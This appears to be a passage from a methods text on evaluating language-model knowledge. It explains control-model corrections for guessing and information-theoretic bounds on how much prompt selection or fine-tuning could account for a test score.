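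The evaluator can still make causal claims if she says what she is comparing. For example, "Demonstrations add 2 points to the fine-tuned model" is specific enough for others to check. She should report scores for both the base and fine-tuned models, with and without demonstrations, because a single difference doesn't show how much the effect of one procedure depends on the other.

### Limiting what the procedure supplied

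The four scores don't show how much the model knew beforehand, so the evaluator still has to put a control model through the same conditions. Suppose the control gets 24% with both procedures. With the correction for guessing used earlier for invented entities, the tested model holds about

$$\frac{0.62 - 0.24}{1 - 0.24} = 0.50$$

or half of the facts. She doesn't have to decide how the demonstrations and fine-tuning share the credit, because the control received both. The true figure would be lower than half if the tested model can get more out of the same hints than the control.

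An evaluator can sometimes limit how much of a score prompt selection could explain, without using a control model, by counting information. Suppose she writes forty prompts before seeing any answers, tests them all on 100 independent questions with two equally likely options, and keeps the prompt with the best score. Choosing among forty prompts supplies at most 5.3 bits. If the model had no other information about the answers, this could raise its average accuracy on those questions from 50% to at most about 64%. A score of 90% would require at least 53 bits, so most of the information must have come from elsewhere. If the prompts contain no hints, it must have come from the weights.

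This kind of ceiling is too high to be useful for long prompts or large training sets, which could carry thousands of bits. For these, the evaluator has to show that the material is independent of the test facts, or measure how much information it gives the model. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) offers a way to measure this in bits, using the same formula for data in the prompt and data trained into the weights. It uses ceilings on those amounts to decide where new data should go. Such ceilings could let an evaluator limit the combined contribution of demonstrations and fine-tuning without separating the two. However, the language model the paper tested this choice on was GPT-2, which is far smaller than the models she is likely to be testing.
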